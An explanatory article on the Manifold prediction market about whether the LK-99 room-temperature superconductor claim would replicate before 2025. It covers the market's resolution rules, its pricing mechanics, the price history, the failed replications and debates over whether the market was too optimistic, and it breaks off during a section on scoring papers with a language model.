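# The Manifold market on LK-99, the claimed room-temperature superconductor

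## The LK-99 claim and the rules of the market

Manifold's *Will the LK-99 room temp, ambient pressure superconductivity pre-print replicate before 2025?* (2023) was a prediction market, where people trade shares that pay out if a stated event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. In July 2023, a South Korean team had claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, is a superconductor at room temperature and normal air pressure. YES shares would pay out if a convincing, independent demonstration confirmed the claim before 2025. About 6,600 people traded in the market, using play money. Its creator resolved it NO on 2 January 2025 because no such demonstration had appeared.

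### Superconductivity and its three signs

A current in an ordinary wire loses energy as heat because the metal resists it, while a current in a superconductor loses none. Physicists have known of the effect since 1911, but only in materials cooled far below freezing or put under enormous pressure. A material superconducts only below a certain temperature, called its critical temperature. In 2023, the highest known critical temperature at normal pressure was about 150 kelvin, or −123 °C. A material with a critical temperature above room temperature would need no cooling.

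The market's creator chose three signs of superconductivity. The first is zero electrical resistance below the critical temperature. No instrument can measure exactly zero, so physicists look for a value below a tiny threshold, but poor contacts or a noisy meter can also produce such a reading. The second is the Meissner effect, in which a material expels magnetic fields as it becomes superconducting and so can hover over a magnet. Hovering alone is weak evidence, because graphite also repels magnets, and a flake with ordinary iron-like magnetism can stand on one edge above a magnet. The third is a phase change, in which the material reorganises in a way loosely comparable to freezing. This usually causes a sharp jump in heat capacity, the heat needed to warm a sample by one degree. A large jump is evidence that the bulk of the sample has changed, rather than a thin thread within it.

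### The preprints of 22 July 2023

The claim came in two preprints, papers posted online before peer review. Lee, Kim and Kwon (2023), in *The First Room-Temperature Ambient-Pressure Superconductor*, put the critical temperature at 400 kelvin (127 °C) or higher and reported zero resistivity and the Meissner effect. Their material was lead apatite, an insulating phosphate mineral, with copper replacing about one in ten lead atoms. Copper ions are smaller than lead ions, so the crystal shrinks by 0.48%, and the researchers argued that the resulting stress creates "superconducting quantum wells", thin regions that confine electrons. Because this explanation fell outside the standard theory of superconductors, it later caused trouble for the market's rules.

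The second preprint, *Superconductor Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O showing levitation at room temperature and atmospheric pressure and mechanism* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2023), followed about two hours later and contained the recipe. It described one sample whose resistivity jumped near 105 °C. Below about 60 °C the readings were noise, which the team took for zero resistivity. Another sample had its transition at 127 °C, the limit of the measuring system, hence the "or higher". The team also filmed a sample partly lifting off a magnet. They conceded that the levitation was not perfect but presented it as the Meissner effect. The Conversation reported disputes among the researchers over whether the work should have been released.

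Anyone with a furnace could check. The recipe has three steps:

1. Mix equal parts of lead oxide and lead sulfate and heat them in air at 725 °C for 24 hours, which yields the mineral lanarkite.
2. Seal copper and phosphorus in an evacuated tube and heat them at 550 °C for 48 hours, which yields copper phosphide.
3. Grind the two products together, seal them in another evacuated tube and heat them at 925 °C for 5 to 20 hours.

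The first two steps can run side by side, so a laboratory with the powders in stock needed less than three days of furnace time. *Room Temperature, Ambient Pressure Superconductivity* (Fourmilab, 2023), an online discussion thread, collected reactions as they came in, including a column by the chemist Derek Lowe in *Science* on 26 July. Lowe pointed out that earlier claims of this kind had concerned materials that take very specialised equipment to make and evaluate. This one, he wrote, would either "fall apart very quickly or be quickly vindicated". An enormous claim that a cheap public test might settle within weeks was attractive to forecasters.

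### Manifold in July 2023

Manifold, which started in 2021, let any user open a market. As Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) explain in *Crowds Believe in You*, that user, called the creator, words the question, sets the starting price and the date when trading ends, and later rules on the result. Creators can also bet in their own markets. When James, one of Manifold's three founders, announced the launch, he admitted that a creator might resolve a market dishonestly, or that traders might simply disagree with the verdict and have no recourse. According to Manifold's FAQ, moderators can now overturn a resolution in exceptional cases, but creators remain free to use their own judgment.

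Manifold's currency is mana (Ṁ). In late July 2023, new users got Ṁ500 for free, according to the site's "About" page, which Fourmilab copied into the thread. The LK-99 market's page later offered newcomers Ṁ1,000. Users could not exchange mana for cash, and betting with it was described in the thread as more like "putting your mouth where your mouth is". They could have mana donated to charity at Ṁ100 to the dollar, so Ṁ500 was worth a $5 donation.

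A YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES, and a NO share pays Ṁ1 if it resolves NO. Traders do not have to find someone to take the other side, because an automated market maker, a formula that always offers to trade, adjusts the price after each bet. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, set out its simplest form. The market maker holds a reserve of y YES shares and n NO shares, and the price of a small purchase of YES is

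price = n / (n + y)

When a trader spends x mana on YES, the market maker turns the money into x new YES shares and x new NO shares and adds them to the reserve. The trader then receives q YES shares, just enough to bring the product of the two reserves back to where it was:

(y + x − q)(n + x) = y · n

Buying YES therefore reduces the reserve of YES shares and raises their price. A design note, Manifold (2022), uses a more general version in which yᵖ · n¹⁻ᵖ stays constant and the price is pn / ((1 − p)y + pn). The weight p is the starting probability the creator chose, according to Manifold's *Guide to Market Types*, so a market can open at any price with equal numbers of YES and NO shares in reserve. When p = ½, the general version gives the same prices as the simple one.

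When a market opens at 50%, the creator's fee, Ṁ50 in Manifold's *Guide to YES/NO markets* (2022), becomes a reserve of 50 YES and 50 NO shares, whose product is 2,500. If someone then bets Ṁ100 on YES, a fifth of a newcomer's free balance, both reserves rise to 150, ignoring trading fees. To bring the product back to 2,500, the market keeps only 2,500 ÷ 150 = 16.67 YES shares and gives the trader the other 133.33, at an average of Ṁ0.75 each. The price of YES rises from 50% to 150 ÷ 166.67, or 90%.

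The mana behind the market maker is the market's liquidity, and the more there is, the less a bet moves the price. With 1,000 shares of each kind in reserve, the same Ṁ100 buys about 191 shares and moves the price from 50% to just under 55%. Manifold explained in its help pages that liquidity grows as more users trade in a market and that anyone can add to it. Traders can also post limit orders, standing offers to buy at a fixed price, which an incoming bet has to use up before it can move the price further. It was therefore far harder for one enthusiast to move the price after thousands of people had traded than on the first day.

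The LK-99 market opened between 22 July, the date of the preprints in its description, and 27 July, when its creator first clarified the rules. It most likely opened at 50%, which is the default and was the starting price of 90% to 95% of markets in the samples that Chen and colleagues drew from the whole platform.

The market's creator, who used the pseudonym QuantumObserver, wrote that high-temperature superconductivity "is not my specific field of expertise". The word "specific" and the creator's apparent familiarity with resistivity thresholds suggest someone who works in a related area of physics or materials science, but this is a guess.

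### What counted as a replication

On 27 July the market's creator, QuantumObserver, wrote that "replicate" would mean convincingly demonstrating superconductivity in LK-99 at room temperature and ambient pressure. The demonstration had to include zero resistance, a phase change and the Meissner effect, along with evidence that the sample was essentially the material in the original paper. QuantumObserver's reason was that traders cared about room-temperature superconductivity, and not about whether another group gets "the same kinda sus data as the original paper". In ordinary scientific usage, replicating a result means repeating the experiment and getting the same data. Under that definition, a laboratory could have followed the recipe, seen the same noisy drop in resistance and the same half-floating flake, and reported a replication without having shown that anything superconducts.

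The phase-change criterion was open to revision from the beginning. A trader, Benjamin Shindel, had suggested that a quantum-well superconductor might not need a phase change, and the first preprint proposed that LK-99 had quantum wells. QuantumObserver thought this possible and offered to adjust the criterion on advice from theorists or experimentalists. Without an adjustment, NO bettors might have won on a technicality even if LK-99 worked as its discoverers said.

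A preprint was enough for a YES. Journals can take many months to review a paper, so a real discovery late in 2024 might have missed the deadline even if physicists already accepted it. By contrast, a question from the forecasting site Metaculus, of which Manifold carried a version, depended on peer-reviewed attempts. Preprints can be wrong or fraudulent, and fraud was a current concern in July 2023. Lowe mentioned in his column that a superconductivity group at Rochester was about to have another paper retracted over suspicions of fabricated data. QuantumObserver therefore planned to wait weeks or months before resolving the market, to give others time to look for manipulation. The creator would also defer to a consensus of specialists on whether a preprint was convincing, and was willing to contact some "beyond the usual twitter personalities", which was important because excited amateurs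 were interpreting every new video.

By 5 August the traders had thought of many more ways the outcome could be unclear, and QuantumObserver published a longer set of rules that overrode the earlier ones wherever the two differed. Much of it covered which materials would count as LK-99. A version with gold or silver in place of the copper would not count without an overwhelming expert consensus. Researchers were already considering such substitutions. On 29 July a team in Shenyang had posted calculations in which gold behaved much like copper in the crystal. Without the exclusion, a success with a related material would have set off an argument about whether it was still LK-99.

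It was harder to set rules for impurities. The recipe starts from lead sulfate, and although the Korean team wrote that the sulfur evaporates, other chemists found copper sulfide in the product. Under the new rules, an experimenter could freely remove such contaminants and could add more of an impurity that the original X-ray data already contained, "up to a point". QuantumObserver would be more lenient if someone showed that the impurity was important to the superconductivity. Experimenters could also make LK-99 by a different route as long as the end product matched. These rules protected YES bettors against the complaint that a cleaner or better-made sample was no longer the same substance, but the creator still had to decide how much added impurity was too much.

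The July list of three signs had begun with zero resistance and ended with the Meissner effect. The August list, now explicitly in order of importance, put the Meissner effect first, zero resistance second and the phase change last. It also defined zero resistance as a resistivity below about 10⁻¹¹ ohm-centimetres, more than 100,000 times lower than that of copper at room temperature. Traders had asked what would happen if LK-99 superconducted only along one-dimensional threads inside an insulator, so that the resistance measured across the whole sample never reached zero. QuantumObserver answered that if the evidence for the Meissner effect was convincing but the evidence for zero resistance was not, experts would decide, because it would be "perverse" to resolve NO against the majority of them.

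The creator reserved three powers for cases the other rules did not cover. If the experts split, the creator could resolve the market to a probability. At 30%, 100 YES shares would pay Ṁ30 and 100 NO shares Ṁ70, so the creator would not have to pick a winner in a dispute the field had not settled. If the experts ignored the creator's messages, the creator could rely on whatever Wikipedia had on the material by 1 January 2025, which would give an unpaid hobbyist without contacts a public source to cite. And if LK-99 led physicists to rewrite the theory of superconductivity, the creator could revise the criteria, since tests designed for known superconductors might not suit a new kind.

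These rules are careful for a play-money question and address what people wanted to know, but they rely on QuantumObserver's discretion. Strictly, the price was the probability that QuantumObserver would say YES after consulting specialists or an encyclopedia, which is close to but not the same as the probability that LK-99 superconducts. The rules also changed, so anyone who bought shares on 28 July was holding them under different terms eight days later. The new ban on gold and silver helped NO, while the new freedom to overlook an awkward resistance curve helped YES.

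Neither version of the rules set conditions for resolving the market to NO early. Repeated failures to make a superconductor could not prove that nobody would succeed by December 2024. A trader who was certain in August 2023 that the claim was false could sell at the current price or wait almost 17 months for a payout.

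## The price from July 2023 to the NO resolution in January 2025

The price of YES was roughly 25% to 30% at the end of July 2023, rose through the 30s in the first days of August, and was back near 10% by 9 August. For most of the remaining 17 months it stayed around 4%.

### The flat bands and the floating flake

At first the price swung widely, as one would expect in a young market where a single newcomer could move it by tens of points. One early visitor to Manifold saw 52% and noted that the figure had been much lower before. By 31 July prices were steadier. In *Surely Nobody’s Going To Rig A US Election To Make A Buck*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander found the two biggest markets on the claim within one percentage point of each other. A commenter on the blog was amazed that traders gave a 25% to 30% chance to a claim that had looked like a scam in the Korean news.

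Two events on 1 August pushed the price higher. The first was a calculation by Sinéad Griffin, a physicist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Electrons in a crystal can only have energies within certain ranges, called bands. In a flat band, an electron's energy changes much less with its momentum than in an ordinary metal, so the electrons move slowly and the forces between them matter more than their motion. Griffin simulated lead apatite with copper in it and found flat bands at the energy of the most easily disturbed electrons. In her abstract, which Fourmilab copied into its thread, she called this a common signature of high critical temperatures in known families of superconductors.

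The calculation described an idealised crystal and tested no sample. Similar bands occur in many materials that superconduct only near 20 kelvin, and in some where magnetism or a distortion of the crystal suppresses superconductivity. The Shenyang team had also found two flat bands in LK-99 three days earlier, so the result was less new than it seemed. Griffin cautioned that the promising bands appeared only when copper replaced lead at one of two possible sites in the crystal, and that copper needs less energy to settle at the other. That was a reason to doubt that the Korean recipe would yield a superconductor in bulk. It also gave optimists a way to explain any failed replication, since the copper might have gone to the wrong site.

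Andrew Cote, a superconducting magnet engineer with a large Twitter following, posted an interpretation of the paper within an hour. The price jumped, then dropped again as other physicists judged the calculation to be weak evidence.

The second event was a video from Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China. A postdoctoral researcher, Wu Hao, and a doctoral student, Yang Li, had made a flake of LK-99 that partly lifted off a magnet, and announced it as a successful verification. A follow-up video was meant to show that the flake was not ferromagnetic (magnetic in the way iron is), but the picture was so blurred that the person who described it on Fourmilab could not make out the sample.

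The first video showed that a magnet could tilt the flake. The researchers had not shown its resistance falling to zero, and the flake did not lock into position above the magnet, as impure superconductors tend to do when magnetic field lines get caught in their defects. People still found the footage persuasive, understandably. *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting half levitation behavior* (2023) points out that most people expect a magnet to attract a ferromagnetic object, so anything that rises looks as if the magnet is repelling it.

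After Griffin's paper came out, Wccftech's *The Quest for Ideal Superconductor* recorded a 26% probability on Polymarket, where people bet real money in cryptocurrency. On 2 August, a links digest by Roots of Progress (2023), a group that writes about technological progress, put Manifold's probability at about one in three.

### How high the price went

Accounts of the peak range from the high 30s to about 60%, but the highest figure comes from a different market. In *Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon*, Marcus Schwarting (2024) plotted a Manifold price that peaked at around 60%, but he cited a question by a user called Ernie about replication in 2023. That market had an earlier deadline and its own pool of traders, so its peak doesn't show how high the price went in QuantumObserver's market.

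On 9 August, Alexander wrote that Manifold and Polymarket had been in the "high-30s" the week before, according to *LK-99*, a page in an archive of his blog. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 8/28/23* (2023), he wrote of "highs in the 40s". The two figures can both be right if the first describes where the price stayed for a few days and the second a spike of minutes or hours, such as the jump after Cote's post. Leaving aside the erratic opening, the price most likely held between 30% and 40% in the first week of August, with a brief high somewhere in the 40s. Real-money prices went about as high, with Polymarket and Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, both reaching the 40s to 50s, according to Astral Codex Ten.

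### How the price became news

Manifold told its investors in a 16 August update that LK-99 had been its largest growth event, with 5.6 million views and 277,000 unique visitors in 30 days. Daily users peaked at 3,500. The company also gained about 3,600 Twitter followers and a $10,000 investment at a valuation cap of $35 million, up from $25 million.

The update attributed the rush partly to a feedback loop. People posted about changes in the price, and those who saw the posts came to the site, received free mana and could bet within minutes. Their bets changed the price again, which led to more posts. The investor Paul Graham was following the odds by 31 July. The loop was fast because Manifold used play money, so newcomers didn't have to deposit anything and the site didn't need a regulator's approval. Kalshi was still preparing its LK-99 market on 2 August, when Manifold's had been running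 for at least six days.

Manifold's staff were puzzled that none of their earlier markets had spread in this way. Their best guess was that LK-99 was a rare case in which the question was important but no credible authority could tell the public how plausible the claim was. In most scientific controversies a reader can look up what the specialists think, but the specialists were still making samples of LK-99 to test, so people turned to the market's probability, which changed by the hour.

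On 31 July, Alexander described the biggest markets as having more than 2,000 traders. By 29 August, this market had over 5,000 traders and more than 40,000 trades, or about eight trades each, according to the description of another market, Manifold's *Will there be a popular market on a new claimed superconductor* (2023). The list of top markets in Accrue's *Manifold Markets* gives a final count of 6,622 traders, so at least three quarters of them had traded by the end of August 2023. Most visitors did not trade. Even if the first 5,000 traders had all arrived during the rush, they would have made up less than 2% of the 277,000 visitors.

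Trading volume eventually reached Ṁ55 million, the second-highest in Accrue's list, behind a market on the 2024 US presidential election. Accrue prints the figure with a dollar sign, but it is in mana. At the charity rate of Ṁ100 to the dollar, it would have been worth $550,000. Even that overstates what people had at stake, because volume counts the same mana every time it changes hands. A trader who puts Ṁ1,000 into YES, sells for the same amount and then repeats both trades adds Ṁ4,000 to the volume without ever having more than Ṁ1,000 at risk.

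### Failed syntheses and two ordinary explanations

V. P. S. Awana and colleagues at India's National Physical Laboratory were among the first to report results. Their sample became weakly magnetic on top of a strong magnet, whereas a superconductor would have expelled the field. Zhiqi Liu's group at Beihang University in Beijing made a sample that behaved like a semiconductor, with a large resistance at room temperature. Physics World collected these results on 15 August. It also reported that Ross Colman, who had joined an attempt streamed live from Charles University in Prague, partly blamed the "messy" instructions for the inconsistencies between laboratories.

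Timokhin, Chen and colleagues at the University of Manchester made LK-99, measured its electrical properties and found no sign of superconductivity, as they reported in *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99* (2023). Awana's group in India suspected that impure ingredients had affected its first sample, so it made another with better ones. *Absence of superconductivity in LK-99 at ambient conditions* (2023) reports that X-ray measurements showed the new sample had the right crystal structure. At 280 kelvin (7 °C), the sample was diamagnetic, meaning that a magnet repels it as it does graphite, but the group found no sign of superconductivity.

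Failures like these could not disprove the claim on their own, because a laboratory that failed to make a superconductor might have made bad LK-99. Griffin's caveat about the two lead sites made this explanation more plausible. The price fell as far as it did because researchers also found ordinary causes for what the Korean team had seen.

One explanation for the levitation came from researchers at Peking University, who found that LK-99 was probably just ferromagnetic, as Roots of Progress (2023) reported in its digest of 9 August. A magnet pulls on a ferromagnetic flake and also twists it so that its long side lines up with the magnetic field. Just above a magnet's pole the field is vertical, so a light, thin flake stands on one edge with the other in the air. This looks very much like a superconductor that is too impure to float completely. *Investigation into the nature behind the interesting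 half levitation behavior* reports that by October 2023, two groups had found their samples to be ferromagnetic and nobody had seen the Meissner effect in a replicated sample.

The other explanation dealt with the resistance. Copper sulfide (Cu₂S), an impurity in LK-99, changes crystal structure at about 104 °C, and its resistance drops steeply as it cools through that temperature. The Korean team had reported a jump in resistivity near 105 °C. A change of crystal structure also shows up in the heat capacity, so the impurity could have mimicked the third sign on QuantumObserver's list too. It cannot bring the resistance to zero, but the Korean team had only inferred zero resistance from noisy readings.

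Some traders had thought another graph was even harder to explain without superconductivity. In a superconductor, the voltage stays at zero until the current reaches a critical value, then suddenly rises. This critical value is lower at higher temperatures. The Korean graph showed both features, and people argued online that it could only mean superconductivity or fraud. Experimental physicists were less convinced, because a strong current heats and expands the contacts between the wires and the sample, which can abruptly change their resistance. A contact that blocks small voltages can also make the meter read close to zero. These effects could have produced the graph without fraud, but they would have had to recur at several temperatures in the right order.

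The copper sulfide explanation was out by 9 August, when Alexander linked to it and gave the price on Manifold and Polymarket as about 10%. On 28 August he put it at 5% to 10%. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), a preprint from November, noted that most of the experiments so far had been done hastily in the first few weeks, but its own replication also found that LK-99 is not a room-temperature superconductor and that phase transitions in the copper sulfide account for the anomalies. By then, almost all the experiments refuted the claim, while theoretical papers continued to come out on both sides. The traders who had bought YES because of Griffin's calculation had relied on theory, which turned out to be the least useful kind of evidence.

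### Why the price stayed near 4%

New claims about LK-99 continued to appear, but Alexander wrote in a later post that they had "totally failed" to move the market away from 4%. In about June 2024 a trader asked whether the price was finally going to stay below 4%, but at the end of August another trader complained that it was still at 4% with two thirds of the year over.

Few physicists would have given LK-99 one chance in 25 by then, but traders had little to gain by pushing the price below 4%. At that price, a hundred NO shares cost Ṁ96 and paid Ṁ100 if the market resolved NO, a profit of 4.2%. Someone who bought them at the beginning of September 2023 had to wait 16 months, which works out at 3.1% a year. If the true chance of a YES was 1%, the expected profit was about 3% for the whole period. The Ṁ96 was also unavailable for other markets, where a good forecaster might hope to earn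 3% in a week. The annual return improved as the deadline approached. NO shares bought at the same price at the end of August 2024 earned 4.2% in four months, equivalent to about 13% a year.

Manifold once lent traders part of the mana they had tied up in open bets, which let them wait for a resolution with less of their own mana locked up. They repaid the loan when the market resolved. For example, a trader with Ṁ96 in NO who had borrowed back Ṁ90 had only Ṁ6 of their own mana in the market. If the market resolved NO, the trader would receive Ṁ100 and have Ṁ10 left after repaying the loan, making the same Ṁ4 profit with Ṁ6 tied up instead of Ṁ96. Manifold later removed the loans, and anyone who bet against LK-99 after that had to lock up the full price. Shortly before the resolution, a trader commented on the market's page that the site had already lent back most of the mana in the big positions,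 and that volume had been much lower since the loans ended.

One trader put Ṁ200,000 into NO late in 2024. Another asked on Manifold whether there were so few opportunities left on the site that 4% a year was attractive. The buyer answered that there were plenty of better returns, but few markets that could absorb so much capital. In a small market, a bet of that size would have moved the price so far that most of the shares would have been bad value. The buyer had been saving a balance of Ṁ4 million for Manifold's sweepstakes, a scheme announced in spring 2024 in which users bet with tokens they can exchange for money (*Mantic Monday 5/13/24*, 2024). Once the sweepstakes had started, the buyer saw no better use for the mana.

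Some traders still bet on YES. One of them bought it repeatedly, Ṁ250 or Ṁ25 at a time, and gave "Faith" as the reason. At 4%, Ṁ250 would have returned about Ṁ6,250 if LK-99 had worked, but the buyer described the purpose as "trying to will this into reality". NO holders encouraged the purchases, since each one let them buy a little more NO at a better price. A commenter pointed out that someone who wants an event to happen might do better to bet against it, because a NO bet lowers the price of YES, and whoever then buys YES has a reason to make the event happen. The commenter conceded that the incentive was weak with play money.

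Larger traders kept the price from rising much. One had a standing order to put Ṁ15,000 into NO if the price reached 8%. Small purchases of YES supported the price, so it stayed in a narrow band before falling to 3% in the autumn of 2024 and to 1% in the last weeks.

### The resolution

In the market's final days, Benjamin Shindel, the trader who had raised the question about quantum wells in July 2023, linked to an August 2023 paper and jokingly called it a "cut and dry replication" that met all the criteria. At least one reader asked whether he was joking.

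QuantumObserver, the market's creator, announced a plan to search the literature that night and then resolve the market NO. QuantumObserver did not expect to find anything, because a real replication "would have been huge news". The search did not change the plan, and the market resolved NO on 2 January 2025. The rules reserved powers for the creator in case experts were divided or the theory was rewritten, but QuantumObserver did not need them. One trader who had bet NO wished the discovery had been real.

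Manifold lists the five largest profits as Ṁ281,600, Ṁ220,339, Ṁ181,803, Ṁ106,336 and Ṁ90,798. They total about Ṁ881,000, or 1.6% of the trading volume. At the 2023 charity rate, the top trader's profit could fund a donation of $2,816. Profits of this size were much easier to make in the first two weeks of August 2023 than in the following 16 months. A trader who bought 100 NO shares on 2 August, when the probability of YES was one in three, paid about Ṁ67 and could sell them a week later for about Ṁ90, a gain of 34%.

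## Was the market wrong in the summer of 2023?

A 40% forecast can be reasonable even if the event doesn't happen. When such forecasts are well calibrated, about six in ten of them resolve NO.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for YES and 0 for NO, so a lower score is better. For a NO outcome, a price of 40% on LK-99 scores (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16, and a price of 10% scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If LK-99 had worked, the scores would have been 0.36 and 0.81. The lower price scored much better, but NO was the likelier result under both forecasts. The 10% forecast gave NO a 90% chance and the 40% forecast gave it a 60% chance, so a NO favours the 10% forecast by only 3 to 2.

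The fall from 40% to 10% is also weak evidence that the market was wrong. Suppose 40% was the right price, and it would next either fall to 10% or rise to 100%. The expected price after the move must then be 40%, so the chance q of a fall satisfies 0.1q + 1 × (1 − q) = 0.4. This gives q = 2/3, so a correctly priced market would have fallen to 10% two times out of three.

Viral claims of room-temperature superconductivity are too rare for anyone to settle whether the market was wrong by checking how often claims priced at 40% came true. The argument about LK-99 has therefore focused on what specialists thought at the time, who was buying, and whether other forecasting methods did better.

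### Sceptical physicists and well-known NO bettors

On 28 August 2023, Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the markets had been "dumb" to believe in LK-99. He said that the smartest physicists he knew had all been very sceptical, and that prices had followed media hype instead of expert opinion. To show that the mistake could be spotted at the time, he cited his own bets against the claim, Ṁ10,000 on Manifold and $100 on Kalshi. He also noted that the biggest NO bettors on Manifold included two of the site's co-founders, several leaderboard record holders, the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz, and Peter Wildeford, a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments). He found nobody comparable among the biggest YES bettors.

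Four weeks earlier, Alexander had been more hopeful. On 31 July he wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the close agreement between the two biggest markets was a sign that they "really are doing their job" on a hard question without an obvious starting probability. But such agreement shows little about accuracy, because traders on both sites were reading the same posts and could look up the other site's price.

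The physicists' doubts were public early, so his change of mind need not be hindsight. Scientific American's *Viral New Superconductivity Claims Leave Many Scientists Skeptical* described them when the preprints first spread. On 29 July, Slashdot's *Many Physicists 'Skeptical' of Spectacular Superconductor Claims* summarised a report in *Science* in which Michael Norman, a theorist at Argonne National Laboratory, said the Korean researchers "come off as real amateurs". While laboratories were still testing the material, TIME also reported that most experts were sceptical.

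But none of these physicists gave a probability, and a person who gives a claim one chance in four is also sceptical of it. Some specialists grew more hopeful as the price rose. Derek Lowe, the experienced chemist who had expected a quick verdict, called himself "guardedly optimistic" in a column copied to a forum on 2 August (mikbone, 2023, *Superconductor room temp ambient pressure*). He cited the Shenyang and Berkeley calculations as very positive developments. Traders who bought YES after Griffin's paper were making the same judgment as Lowe.

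The list of NO bettors also has a weakness, because Alexander published it after the price had collapsed. Some of the large positions may date from mid-August, when a NO bet meant agreeing with nearly everyone. People at the top of a leaderboard also have a lot of mana, so they would be among the biggest bettors on either side. But that does not explain why so many of them chose the same side 16 months before the market resolved.

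Traders did not need to know much physics to doubt the claim. Yudkowsky wrote in *My current LK99 questions* that he had been betting on "nontechnical priors and market sentiment reckoning", at first because people online seemed surer of YES than the markets were. He tried to calculate a probability properly but gave up because he was too unsure of some important quantities. He still had a general expectation that sensational claims fail. Any trader could have applied it on the first day, since no earlier claim of room-temperature superconductivity had survived scrutiny. This makes a price of 40% look too high even without the later laboratory results, although it does not show exactly what the price should have been.

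### Similar prices for different questions

Alexander considered blaming the high price on Manifold's free mana, but dropped the idea because prices on Polymarket and Kalshi, which use real money, had gone about as high. But the questions differed between sites. nishio's *Polymarket* preserves a copy of that site's rule, Kalshi's *SUPERCON* sets out its contract terms, and a smaller Manifold market on peer-reviewed replications reproduces the criteria of a Metaculus question.

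| Question | What YES required | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| QuantumObserver's market on Manifold | One convincing demonstration in LK-99, with a preprint being enough | End of 2024 |
| Polymarket | At least two independent replications of the first preprint's results | End of 2023 |
| Kalshi | A paper in a leading journal on any material that superconducts above 296 kelvin (23 °C) | End of 2024 |
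| Metaculus, peer-reviewed replication | A peer-reviewed, independent replication with a critical temperature above 400 kelvin | End of 2024 |

Polymarket required two replications within five months, while QuantumObserver's market required one within 17 months, so YES should normally have been cheaper on Polymarket. But Polymarket's wording was looser, and two laboratories with the same doubtful data might have been enough for a YES. Kalshi required peer review but set no limit on pressure. A trader noted in Manifold's *Room-temp superconductor reported in major journal by end of 2024?* that a high-pressure superconductor unrelated to LK-99 could therefore produce a YES.

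Markets with such different terms should have had different prices, but all three peaked at roughly the same height. This suggests that many traders were betting on the headline and had not read the rules, which gives Alexander's view some support. Polymarket also had a side market on whether the average YES price on 6 August would be between 15 and 65 cents, which drew $201,000 in volume from 77 traders, according to Struct.

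On Metaculus, where people submit probabilities without buying shares, 417 forecasters gave a 10% chance that the first independent attempt would confirm the claim, and the question resolved No on 1 August. That forecast is compatible with Manifold's higher price at the end of July, because a laboratory could easily spoil its first sample of a material that really worked. If LK-99 had a 25% chance of being a superconductor, and the first attempt to confirm a real one had a 40% chance of success, the chance of confirmation was 0.25 × 0.4, or 10%. Alexander added that Metaculus's raw probabilities otherwise resembled everyone else's.

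### Whether more traders made the forecast worse

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, argued in the comments on his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective, that the price had simply responded to excited tweets and that "the more people, the worse it was". He thought an earlier market on a paper in *Nature* had produced a better forecast with less trading volume.

The paper was probably the one on a superconductor that Ranga Dias's group at Rochester published in March 2023. If so, the comparison is imperfect, because *Nature* had already retracted an earlier paper by the group, which gave traders an obvious reason for distrust. In the LK-99 market, it is also hard to separate the effect of new traders from the effect of the news, because Griffin's calculation and the video from Huazhong both drew people to the site and gave them reasons to raise their estimates.

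Austin Chen, one of Manifold's founders, gave better evidence for Hoel's view while defending prediction markets. In a reply that he also posted on his own page as akrolsmir, he agreed that the market had been "consistently overoptimistic" and said that newcomers from Twitter had outweighed experienced traders for a week or so. He wrote that the same thing had happened in the 2020 US primaries, when Andrew Yang's online following pushed up his price on the betting site PredictIt. Chen had made the largest profit on LK-99 at that point, worth about $2,000, by betting NO.

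Chen also noted that the market had twice as many YES traders as NO traders, yet the price stayed well below 40%. He inferred that the average NO trader had staked about three times as much as the average YES trader. The arithmetic is right for a price of 40%. One YES share and one NO share together cost Ṁ1, of which the YES buyer pays Ṁ0.40 and the NO buyer Ṁ0.60. The NO side therefore stakes 1.5 times as much in total, and because it has half as many traders, each stakes three times as much on average. At a price of 30%, the ratio would be about 4.7. These figures are rough because people bought at different prices and the market maker also held shares.

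Traders betting on LK-99 outnumbered those betting against it by two to one. The NO traders' larger stakes lowered the price, but not far enough. Some of Hoel's readers blamed thin liquidity. One suggested that a superconductivity expert would join in for the chance to turn $1,000 into $20,000. Betting against a hyped claim pays far less. With YES at 40%, a NO share costs 60 cents, so $1,000 returns at most $1,667. Polymarket could not legally serve Americans, and Kalshi limited each member's position to $25,000. Alexander had argued that a prediction market is either accurate or a source of free money, but he made only $30, partly because depositing money at Kalshi took too long.

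Hoel doubted that more money would help, replying that cryptocurrencies are worth trillions of dollars and scams are still common among them. He argued more persuasively that scientific claims are hard to value, because traders have to start afresh with each one, while investors in shares have established methods for valuing a company.

Other readers credited the market with correcting itself within weeks. But it did so mostly after laboratories had published failed replications and ordinary explanations, when anyone following the news could have reached the same conclusion. Another reader cited the economist Fischer Black's generous standard, which counts a market as efficient if its price is within a factor of two of the true value 90% of the time. Under that standard, a price of 40% would be acceptable if the right probability was 20% or more.

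One defender of the market warned against hindsight, pointing out that teams all over China had rushed to replicate the claim. Their rush is better evidence of how valuable a success would have been than of how likely it was. Even a 1% chance of success can justify a test that takes a few days and cheap powders. Ross Colman told Physics World that his colleagues in Prague wanted to "be part of the history in case of a real breakthrough".

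Chen's main defence was that markets leave a record of who was right, which helps people decide whom to trust later. That is an advantage over an argument on Twitter, but a single market is weak evidence of skill. Someone who bets against every sensational claim would have done well on LK-99 but would miss the rare discovery. Profits also depend on more than accuracy. In his August post, Alexander described a play-money tournament with 999 entrants in which the top 20 were all very accurate. Apart from luck, their rankings depended on speed, quick reinvestment and skill at guessing what other players would do.

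### A probability calculated from the papers

Marcus Schwarting tested a method that did not use social media. His experiment appears in *Submissions and Reflections from the 2024 Large Language Model (LLM) Hackathon*, by Zimmermann, Bazgir and colleagues (2024). He collected 160 papers on LK-99 from Google Scholar and sorted them by publication date. He then gave each abstract to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and asked whether the abstract supported, contradicted or was neutral towards the hypothesis that LK-99 is a room-temperature superconductor.

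Each answer updated a running estimate. If the current estimate is μ with variance σ², and a paper points to the value m with variance s², the new estimate is

(μ/σ² + m/s²) / (1/σ² + 1/s²)

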